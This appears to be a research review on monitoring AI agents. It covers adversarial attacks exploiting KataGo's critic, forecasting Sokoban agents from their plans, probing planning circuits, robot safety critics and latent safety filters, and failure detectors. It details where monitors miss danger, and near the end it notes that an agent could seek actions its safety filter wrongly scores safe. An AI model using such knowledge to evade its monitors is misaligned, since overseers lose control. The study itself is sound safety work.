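In these games, an opponent led the program into positions that its critic misjudged. An agent's own planner can also lead it into situations its critic misjudges, even without an opponent (see "How planning and training can make value estimates misleading").

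### Defences and later results

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. Later networks hardly ever lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. One alternative was to repeat the contest for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The other was to build a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. All three programs lost many games even when they searched 65,536 visits per move:

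| Defence | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The adversaries in the table all won by capturing rings, with variations that look minor to a person. Practice from ring positions and repeated training against adversaries both largely protected KataGo from the attacks it had trained on, but not from new ones. The transformer program had trained only against itself, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary. Its failure also counts against part of Wu's explanation, because a transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues think self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots, is the more likely cause, but they don't rule out that a much deeper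 transformer would do better.

Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It exploited the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo's developer examined the network's raw outputs and described the result in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments. The superko rule decides who wins in these positions, and the network receives the rule as an input, but changing the rule did not change its predictions. This error was only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrected it more easily than the ring error.

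The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the exact win rates may not apply to current versions. Similar errors have since turned up in other programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a network that badly misjudged positions in a problem involving a rare pattern of sacrifice and recapture, rating one position 0.99 for the wrong side. The paper suggests that training included too few examples of the pattern. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that, in a card game, agents of nearly equal strength were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although it made only one such test per agent. Good results against ordinary opponents are therefore a poor guide to how an agent, or its critic, will do against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

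### Whether another signal would have come earlier

KataGo's critic did not detect the danger, so its value estimates could not warn of it. A natural reply is that an observer could look for disagreement among several critics instead of relying on one.

Comparing different critics would probably not have exposed the error about the rings, because they would all have rated the ring as safe. Wu tried such positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three Go programs that other teams had trained separately, and all three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. Tseng's transformer made the same kind of error, even on a small board.

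The adversary's critic produced different estimates from KataGo's. In the games that ended with an early pass, it gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning just before the end, and the adversary won 98.8% of them. In the ring games, its estimates were less confident than KataGo's and changed more gradually, so a comparison might have shown a gap before the collapse. But this critic was trained on thousands of games in which KataGo fell into the trap, so anyone who had such a critic would already have found the weakness.

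Comparing shallow and deep search is more promising. In eight of the ten positions described above, a search of 1,600 visits chose a losing move and a search of 500,000 visits chose a winning one. A monitor that repeated the search with about 300 times as many visits could have raised an alarm in time. However, an expert picked those positions in hindsight, and the researchers recorded only the top move, not how far the win estimate changed. Deeper search must also change the preferred move in many harmless positions, and the experiment gives no false alarm rate. In the five positions that KataGo got wrong with 1 billion visits, even a thousandfold increase in search would not have revealed a winning move.

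Sudden swings in the estimate are weaker evidence. In some lost games, KataGo's estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. In one randomly chosen game, the swings came between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players repeatedly captured and recaptured the same point. Wang and colleagues do not say whether KataGo could still have won by then, and such fights can also unsettle the estimate in a sound game. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* proposes another measure, the label change rate, to find positions where an AlphaZero program is uncertain and choose where extra practice games should begin. Whether this measure would flag a position that the critic scores at 99% is an open question.

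A monitor could also check the critic for consistency. Rotating the board, which exposed errors in noughts and crosses, would probably not help, because the rotated board still contains the ring. Moving a stone to break the ring exposes the error even before the ring is in any danger, but someone has to know that this change should make no difference.

The network's internal activations may show the earliest sign. When Wang and colleagues compared positions with and without a complete ring, a few groups of activations in the 26th layer differed across the whole board. A probe trained on them might flag a vulnerable ring while the win estimate was still above 99%. The researchers did not build one, and they knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already used them to beat KataGo.

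## An experiment on forecasting what planning agents will do

KataGo's win estimate did not reflect the danger to its rings, but the network's activations may have contained a sign of it. An observer might therefore learn more from other parts of an agent than from its critic. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how much access to an agent's internal computation improves forecasts of what it will do next. One motivating example is a self-driving car about to run a red light, where a forecast even a few steps ahead would leave time to intervene.

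### Four agents and two forecasts

The experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels also contained a blue square that did not affect the reward.

The researchers trained four kinds of agent on 25 million steps of play each. MuZero searches its world model with a hand-designed procedure. Thinker (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns how to use a world model, and usually takes 19 imagined steps before each real one. DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) has no world model, but it has a memory and runs its network several times per move. It behaves as if it plans, since it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute. IMPALA, an actor-critic variant, has no world model and shows no sign of planning.

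For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast its behaviour. Some predictors received only the current state of the game and the agent's current action. Others also received part of the agent's inner state, meaning the computation behind its choice of action:

| Agent | Type of planning | Inner state that the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit, by a fixed search | The imagined line of play that the search visited most |
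| Thinker | Explicit, by a learned search | All the imagined lines of play |
| DRC | Implicit | Activations in its memory |
| IMPALA | None | Activations in its last image-processing layer |

Each predictor learned from between 1,000 and 50,000 steps of the agent's play, and the researchers tested it on 10,000 more. One task was to forecast the agent's next five actions, with no credit unless all five were right. The other was to forecast whether the agent would stand on the blue square within five steps. The measure for this task was the F1 score:

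F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of predicted visits that happen, and R is the share of actual visits that the predictor catches. A predictor that catches half the visits and has no false alarms scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

### What the plans added

With 50,000 training steps, access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of the action forecasts from 40% to 87%. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. If errors at the five steps were independent, 40% would correspond to about 83% accuracy on each action, and 87% to about 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much as MuZero's. Activations helped less, and Chung and colleagues describe the gain as moderate for DRC and minimal for IMPALA.

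Explicit plans were much more useful to the predictor than the other agents' activations, partly because a plan already lists the actions the predictor has to forecast. The predictor had to learn to decode activations from a limited number of examples, so the activations may have contained more information than it extracted. The comparison also covers four different agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the inner state as cleanly as a test on a single agent would.

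The blue square never affects the agents' reward. This makes it a better model of a dangerous plan, because an agent's reward may also leave out something that people care about. Plans clearly improved forecasts about the square for MuZero and Thinker, but activations did not improve them for DRC or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that those two agents may not represent the square, since it has no effect on their reward.

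The planning agents represented the blue square because the researchers trained every world model in the experiment to predict the full picture of the game. An extra training penalty for errors in that picture kept irrelevant details such as the square in it, without harming the agents' play. The experiment therefore shows how useful plans can be when designers make them readable. With an ordinary MuZero, whose hidden states need not resemble the game, an observer could read the planned moves but might not see what they would affect.

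The predictors also learned from examples of the event they were predicting, and nobody has thousands of recorded disasters to train on. A readable plan partly avoids this problem, since a simple program could check whether the agent stands on a forbidden square in any imagined picture, without needing past examples.

### Running the agent in a simulated world

An observer who can't decode an agent's activations can instead run a copy of the agent in a learned world model and see what it does. Chung and colleagues compare reading the inner state to recording an animal's neural activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching it.

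The researchers tried simulation on DRC and IMPALA. For each forecast, they let the agent's policy act for five steps in a world model trained for that purpose, then gave the resulting sequence to the predictor. One run per forecast was enough because the policy and the world model were both deterministic. They did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, which plan again at every step. At the fifth simulated step, such an agent would look another five steps ahead, so the world model would have to stay accurate for about ten steps.

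With simulation, forecasts for DRC and IMPALA became better than those that used MuZero's and Thinker's plans, both for actions and for the blue square. The world model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one went on to do.

Few real environments are as easy to model as Sokoban, so the researchers repeated the experiment in three settings where the world model was inaccurate:

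- They made the world model much smaller. In one example, it let the agent push a box through a wall and left out the blue square.
- They replaced the agent's action with no action 25% of the time. The world model couldn't represent chance, so the agent gradually faded from the predicted pictures.
- They displayed the agent up to one square from its true position. In the example for this setting, it vanished from the predictions altogether.

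Action forecasts based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. Chung and colleagues explain that a search can work with poor pictures of the future as long as its predictions of reward and value are good. But a simulated agent has to act on those pictures, and if a distorted picture is unlike anything the agent saw in training, it behaves differently from the real agent.

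For forecasts about the blue square, plans held up better in some cases and simulation in others. A plan may list the right moves without showing that they lead to the blue square, if the square is missing from the imagined pictures. These results are less certain than the main ones because the researchers trained only one agent of each kind per setting instead of three.

### What the value estimates contributed

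The experiment does not show whether a critic's scores would have helped the predictor. For MuZero, the predictor received the states, actions and rewards along the most visited line in its search, but no value estimates. The critic still indirectly influenced this information, because its scores guide the search.

Thinker's predictor did receive value estimates. Along with the imagined states and actions, it received the summary that Thinker uses to choose a move, a list of typically fewer than 100 numbers. According to the *Thinker* paper, the list contains predicted rewards and value estimates, the average and highest return among the imagined lines, and the number of times the agent tried each action. These returns also include value estimates, as TD-MPC2's scores do.

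Chung and colleagues did not remove these value estimates to test their effect. Their additional tests varied how many of MuZero's imagined lines and how much of DRC's and IMPALA's activations the predictor received. MuZero's plans helped about as much without value estimates as Thinker's did with them, which may mean that the estimates added little. This is weak evidence, though, because the agents plan differently and the predictor received all of Thinker's imagined lines but only one of MuZero's.

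To measure the critic's contribution, researchers would have to train four predictors for the same agent on the same recorded play:

| Predictor | Information about the plan |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Values alone | Value estimates at each imagined step |
| Plan content alone | Imagined states and actions |
| Both | Value estimates, states and actions |

To keep the critic's influence out of the version that uses only plan content, researchers would need to supply several imagined lines in random order, without marking which one the search preferred. If forecasts from values alone beat the baseline, a critic would be useful even when nobody can read the plans. It would also be worth watching when people can read them, if forecasts from values and plan content together beat those from plan content alone.

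How much value estimates help probably depends on the event being forecast. They could hardly help to forecast a visit to the blue square, because the reward leaves it out, just as the delivery robot's reward left out injuries. They should help much more with an event that makes the level impossible to finish, such as pushing a box into a corner, because the agent can then no longer earn the reward of 10 for finishing. A fair comparison would include both kinds of event.

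*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) gives another, more general reason to doubt that values alone would be enough. It shows that an agent's intended sequence of actions cannot be recovered from its value estimates for individual actions. The paper proposes recording which states the agent expects to visit during training, which requires considerable memory and computing.

Value estimates could still be useful when an agent's plans are readable. In an example from the *Thinker* paper, the agent imagines four sensible ways to push boxes towards targets, then follows the third for the next five steps, probably because of its high predicted return. The imagined pictures show the agent's options, and the predicted returns help to forecast which one it will choose.

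### Plans inside Sokoban agents

DRC's activations improved the action forecasts only moderately, and Chung and colleagues could not determine why they helped. The activations might have contained a plan, or just described the current position in a form easier to learn from. Later studies found that DRC does form plans and that people can read them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each prediction used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer of the network. These probes did far better than probes that received the game's picture. When the researchers drew the predictions as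 arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The plans also affected what the agent did. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and edited its activations to remove the short route from its plan and add the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% after random edits of similar size. Redirecting a box in another 200 levels was harder and succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts.

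These levels were deliberately simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar agent on difficult ones. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, ten times as far ahead as the forecasts in Chung's experiment. Editing the plan was less reliable than in the simple levels. In 49% of cases, the box moved in the direction the researchers had chosen. Edits tended to fail when they would have left a box stuck.

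A plan needs time to form, which limits how early an observer can rely on it. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. At the start of these detours, its plan was worse than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51% against 68%), and it then improved faster than usual. When the agent had to wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early detours disappeared. An observer should therefore check whether the plan is still changing before acting on it.

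In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the network in enough detail that they no longer needed probes. They examined all 96 of its channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the game board, and found 59 that store planned paths. In a channel for boxes moving right, for example, a high activation on a square means that the agent plans to push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

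The network builds these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative activations that spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two paths remain, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. The channels therefore act partly like a critic, since they help the agent choose between plans, but they don't measure a plan's value as the agent's real critic should. The reward penalizes every extra step, yet the activations don't get weaker on longer paths. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target sooner, and the researchers got it to take the longer one.

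This makes the output of DRC's actual critic a poor guide to how the agent chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably calculates its estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. They did not test this, but if they are right, the estimate reflects how much of the plan remains but not its route, which an observer could recover from the channels. In the earlier study, they had also tried and failed to find a separate value for each plan inside the network.

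Sokoban is unusually well suited to looking for plans. The game is played on a grid and the network's activations form a matching grid, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They also knew in advance that a plan would consist of moves and pushes. Even so, they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in a network of only 1.29 million parameters. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without memory and in a small version of Pac-Man, but it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

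## Robots with a critic trained to predict failure

Designers who know which event they want to prevent can train a critic to predict it, even if the task reward leaves it out, as the Sokoban reward left out the blue square. Such a safety critic predicts failures such as collisions or spills. A bad reading from it indicates predicted danger, while one from a task critic may only mean that the goal is far away. Researchers have tested safety critics mainly on robots, whose failures people can see and label.

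### How a safety critic scores danger

The designers start with a margin, ℓ(z), a number that is positive when situation z is acceptable and negative when the robot has already failed. For a car near a pillar, the margin could be the distance to the pillar minus a minimum gap. The margin covers only the present. The safety critic extends it to the future with an equation from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out which situations make failure unavoidable:

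V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}

Here f(z, a) is the situation the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it always takes its safest action. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose a robot has just jerked up an open bag of sweets by the closed end. In state A, the sweets are sliding but still inside the bag, so ℓ(A) = 2. If the robot stops, it reaches state B, with a few sweets on the table and ℓ(B) = −1. If it keeps lifting, it reaches state C, with most of them on the table and ℓ(C) = −3. Neither situation improves or gets worse afterwards, so V(B) = −1 and V(C) = −3. Then

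V(A) = min{2, max(−1, −3)} = min{2, −1} = −1

A camera would show nothing wrong in state A, but the value is already negative because both actions lead to a spill.

An ordinary critic adds up rewards, so a later success can offset a failure. With a reward of 10 for delivering the bag and a penalty of 5 for spilling, a plan that does both is worth 5 before discounting. The safety value takes a minimum instead of a sum, so a later success can't offset the spill.

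Once the value is negative, however, a warning comes too late to prevent the failure, so a safety filter uses a threshold slightly above zero. The filter predicts the situation that would follow the task policy's next action. If the critic's value for that situation is above the threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value according to the same critic.

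Training usually requires a discounted version of the equation, which has a single solution that the critic can learn:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}

Discounting can hide danger that is several steps away. With γ = 0.9, state A has a value of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7. If the robot is two steps from the same spill and the margin is still 2, the value is −0.43. At three steps it is −0.19, and at four steps it is about +0.03, even though the robot still can't avoid the spill. Setting γ closer to 1 or raising the threshold gives earlier warning.

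Safety critics predate the current filters. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic to estimate the probability that an action in a given situation would lead to a future failure, then limited later policies to actions unlikely to do so. Their agents failed much less often while learning new tasks than agents trained by earlier methods. *Recovery RL* (2020) added a second policy that takes over when a failure is likely. Its ratio of task successes to failures was 2 to 20 times higher than that of earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical robot.

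### Safety values from camera images

A spill is easy to see but hard to describe in a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore compute the safety value from the hidden states of a world model trained on camera images. They call the result a latent safety filter, "latent" meaning hidden. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network learns the margin from those labels. The safety critic and its fallback policy then learn entirely from sequences generated by the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause any more failures.

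The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. A computer can calculate exactly which of the car's positions and headings make a crash unavoidable, so they could check every answer the filter gave. Trained on images of 2,000 random drives, the filter caught 98.6% of the dangerous states and gave false alarms in 2.7% of the safe ones. A safety critic that received the car's true position and heading caught 95%, with about 1% false alarms. The filter's fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs that started from states in which a crash was still avoidable.

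Dangerous states made up 22% of this test, so about nine in ten alarms were real. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1 in 1,000 states were dangerous, just 3.5% of alarms would be real. False alarms matter less for a filter, which only changes a movement, than for an alarm that calls a person.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The task policy, a DreamerV3 agent, had already trained with a penalty for knocking them over. The researchers compared it with and without their filter, and with a filter based on Srinivasan's safety critic, called SQRL, at two thresholds. Each version had 50 attempts:

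| Version | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 without stopping the robot from finishing, though with so few attempts, chance could explain part of the difference. In one recorded failure, the safety value became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the margin became negative at step 28, when they had fallen. An observer watching the safety value would have known about the failure 14 steps early, but by the critic's estimate it was already unavoidable.

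The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of the robot picking up the bag safely, and 150 of it spilling sweets. The researchers produced a careless policy by training it on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. The filter reduced that to 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A careful policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without the filter.

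The same filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. The filter failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. With the classic M&Ms, it began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues think the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar but the world model could not predict how they would move.

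### Hazards outside the training data

A safety critic that learns from imagined sequences inherits the world model's mistakes. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside. A critic trained on that prediction would learn that entering the area was safe.

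The researchers' solution was to count unfamiliarity as a kind of failure. They trained several networks to predict the next hidden state and measured their disagreement, u, using a formula that leaves out disagreement due to ordinary randomness. The new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant and ε is the highest disagreement that counts as familiar. If ℓ(z) = 2, κ = 1, ε = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the margin is −0.3, and the filter steers away from a situation that looks safe. The researchers set ε by conformal prediction, a method that uses recordings held back from training to limit how often familiar situations will exceed the threshold.

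Their tests on the simulated car also show how much the original filter depends on examples of failure. They trained both filters on 1,000 safe drives plus a varying number of random ones, some of which crashed. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and on dangerous ones, so guessing scores 50%:

| Random drives added | Original filter | Filter with uncertainty |
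|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

Without any failures in its training data, the original filter was no better than guessing. Even ten random drives helped a lot, and with enough of them the uncertainty measure made no difference.

The benefits were also large on a real robot that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. It still collapsed in 82% of replays with the original filter but in only 8% with the new one. In a simulated task of pulling a block from a stack, the policy failed in 41% of 1,000 attempts without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with the new one. But the new filter overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the original, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%.

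*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts this caution as the robot works. Its filter compares each predicted hidden state with the one inferred from the next camera image. If the predictions have been poor, it checks a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them. This resembles monitoring prediction error, but the error is in the predicted state rather than the predicted reward.

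### Hazards the sensors do not show

A world model trained on similar situations can still lack the information needed to recognize a danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter trained with an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 attempts, while one trained with only an ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

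The researchers then trained a third world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. With this model, the filter needed only the ordinary camera during use. It lifted the pan every time, but usually earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but it couldn't estimate how close the danger was.

In another experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could see a spill but could not show in advance whether there was anything to spill. A camera-only model gave a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. The researchers then adjusted both alarms to miss about 12% of spills and tested each on 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

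| Sensors | Full bottles stopped | Empty bottles stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 86% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 86% | 40% |

The camera-only alarm stopped nearly everything, so it prevented many spills but gave almost no information about which bottles were dangerous.

A world model may also discard sensor information that the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) found that a planner's hidden states grouped almost every safe move with at least one hazardous move. Training a separate hidden state for safety reduced that share to less than half. At the main setting, a filter using this separate state refused about half as many safe actions.

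Other work tries to make the filters more general. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies one to obstacle avoidance on a real humanoid robot. *CrossSafe* (2026) aims to develop filters that transfer between robot bodies. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims to develop filters that accept safety rules stated in words. Nakamura's method has to compute a new safety value for every added rule, which these filters would avoid.

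Overriding a robot too often can keep it from finishing its task. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that uses the positions of objects instead of a learned critic. The filter reduced unwanted contact but also lowered average task success from 66.0% to 49.1%. In one case, the robot had to pick up an onion near some bottles, and the filter kept pulling the gripper away until time ran out.

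### Detectors that read a robot model's features

The robots in Cui's experiments run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Many of these models learn by copying human demonstrations, without rewards, so they have no critic. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that predicts failure from the activations in such a model's last layer. Training the probe requires only a label of success or failure for each recorded attempt, not the time at which things went wrong.

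On tasks absent from its training, SAFE gave a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one 78% of the time, averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator. The best alternative, which measured how close the activations were to those from earlier successes and failures, did so 74% of the time. Methods based on the model's uncertainty about its next output scored 54% to 62% on the two combinations where they applied. SAFE's advantage over the simple distance measure is modest, but SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

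These figures use the highest score from the whole attempt, so they don't measure how early the warning came. To check the timing, the researchers marked the moment in each simulated failure when a person would think the robot had failed or needed help. SAFE's alarms often came early in the attempt and potentially before that moment. In the examples from a real robot, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its grip.

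*FailureSpot* (2026) trains a detector using precise failure times for a small part of the data. At the detector's most accurate setting, the average alarm time was earlier than the average marked failure time. This is encouraging, but very early alarms could offset many late ones in that average.

A detector can also score well by recognising the aftermath of a failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 for every monitor on one set of simulated tasks. On a physical robot, monitors based on named features reached only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks. These tasks had just 11 and 14 recorded failures, but simulated data cut to the same size still gave medians of 0.86 to 1.00. The gap came mainly from how much of the aftermath was recorded. In simulation, a failed attempt ran until time was up, so about 65% of its images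 came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped the attempt after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% did. The images before the failure matter most for a warning, and they may have contributed little to the high simulated scores.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that don't depend on recognising past failures. One measures whether the robot's successive plans are inconsistent, and the other whether its internal features are unlike those in training. Each sometimes detects failures that the other misses. Both can miss a failure if the robot's plans stay consistent and its internal features resemble those in training.

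### Task values as failure alarms

Some recent robot models include a value function. *π∗0.6* (2025) trains one alongside the robot model and uses it to show the model which recorded actions were better than expected. According to *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026), no operator reads this signal while the robot works. *ValueFormer* provides a live display of its own critic's output as the critic monitors a two-armed robot making sandwiches.

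ValueFormer has two outputs. One is an ordinary task value, which rises as the sandwich nears completion and falls gradually after a mistake. The other estimates the probability that the robot is making a mistake right now. In one example, somebody disturbed the robot and it skipped the lettuce. The failure probability jumped to 1.00, but the task value barely moved, because its training target changes by about 1% every half second, while the target for the failure output switches at once. Sa and colleagues could not get a single output to do both.

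The system records each time a person takes over the robot's controls, and these records provide labels of probable mistakes with little extra work. Adding them to the hand-labelled mistakes raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94. At a false alarm rate of 5% per image, the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds. The training target placed each mistake 1.5 seconds before the takeover, which probably accounts for much of that lead. The predictions came several seconds after the mistake itself.

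Other researchers do use task values to flag failing attempts. *Robometer* (2026) checks whether predicted progress stalls or falls sharply, as it does when the robot drops an object. It also catches a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing, because predicted progress towards the instructed task stays low. In an example from *Motus2* (2026), the value fell from 0.18 to −0.53 when a robot that had to sort objects into separate containers released them all into one. *DreamAvoid* (2026) trains a task value to predict the change in progress and sets the target to −1 for any irreversible failure, so that the value includes a safety signal.

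*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a systematic test of value models on recordings of 35 tasks. Some recordings contain an error that the robot ignores, corrects, or tries and fails to correct. A good model's value estimate should fall at the error, rise during an attempt to correct it, and fall again if the attempt fails. Flora, the best model overall among those that had not seen a demonstration of the task, scored 81 for tracking progress but only 16 for handling failure and recovery. No model scored above 18 for handling failure and recovery. One model tracked progress well in successful recordings but did poorly when the researchers played them backwards, which suggests that its value estimate tends to rise with time whatever the robot is doing.

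### From spills to deliberate harm

Nakamura and colleagues also let a person control the robot by hand. The filter overrode the person's movement when they tried to yank the bag up by its closed end, slowed it when they moved the bag from side to side, and did nothing when they lifted the bag by its open end. The filter could work without any information about what the person intended because it scores what will happen to the sweets.

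A safety critic has an advantage over a task critic because its designers have to label only the bad outcome. The equation then carries the low value back to the actions that lead there. A plan that nobody has thought of can therefore get a low safety value, as long as it ends in a labelled kind of failure and the world model predicts that failure.

A kind of harm the filter wasn't trained on is much harder to catch. Suppose a kitchen robot has a filter trained on spills and collisions, and the robot pours cleaning fluid into a drinking glass. Nothing spills or collides, so the margin might stay at 2 throughout. Every safety value would then be min{2, 2} = 2, and the filter would allow every step.

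The other signals would probably miss it too. Pouring a liquid into a glass is a familiar movement, so networks that predict the next state would make similar predictions. An ordinary camera might not distinguish the fluid from water, just as it could not show the temperature of the wax. A detector trained on failed attempts would have no failure to detect, since the robot is succeeding at its task. Of the three things a warning could concern, these detectors cover expected failure, and they cover harm only where the designers have labelled it as failure.

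Designers could label broader outcomes, such as injury to a person, which would cover many plans at once. But they can't injure people to collect examples, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that even ordinary robot failures can be costly and unsafe to collect. Simulated injuries or written rules might replace some of the examples, but somebody would still have to anticipate the harm. Byrnes's proposed assessor, which would judge whether a plan gets anybody hurt, would face the same shortage of labels. The harm may also come long after the robot has finished, since someone might not drink from the glass until the next day. In the car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues limited imagined sequences to 25 steps because longer ones drifted too far from the training data.

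The policies in these experiments were careless or badly trained, and none had learned to get past the filter. KataGo's critic also seemed reliable until researchers trained an opponent to find its mistakes. An agent pursuing a forbidden outcome could look for actions that the safety critic wrongly scores as safe. A low failure rate with clumsy policies is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would work against a capable agent.

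## Language model agents, which often have no critic to read

An agent built on a large language model reads a task, writes reasoning and a command, reads the result, and continues until it reports that it has finished. Most such agents run without a critic, so there is no value estimate to watch. Researchers have therefore looked for a substitute inside the language model.

### Critics in language model training

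In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the situation, and each new token (a word or part of a word) is an action. Many tasks give a single reward at the end, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Without discounting, the value of an unfinished attempt is then the probability that it will succeed.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method in early work on training from human feedback, trains a critic to estimate this value at every token. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a command, training tends to make that command more likely. The critic isn't needed to generate text, so developers normally run the policy alone after training. A critic also takes a lot of computing resources, and *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes it as a second model the size of the policy.

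Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four answers succeed, the average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. The successful answers get +1, the others get −1, and training makes the successful ones more likely. These scores can't serve as a warning because they exist only after every attempt has finished. Every token in an answer also gets the same score, so the scores don't show which step ruined a failed attempt.

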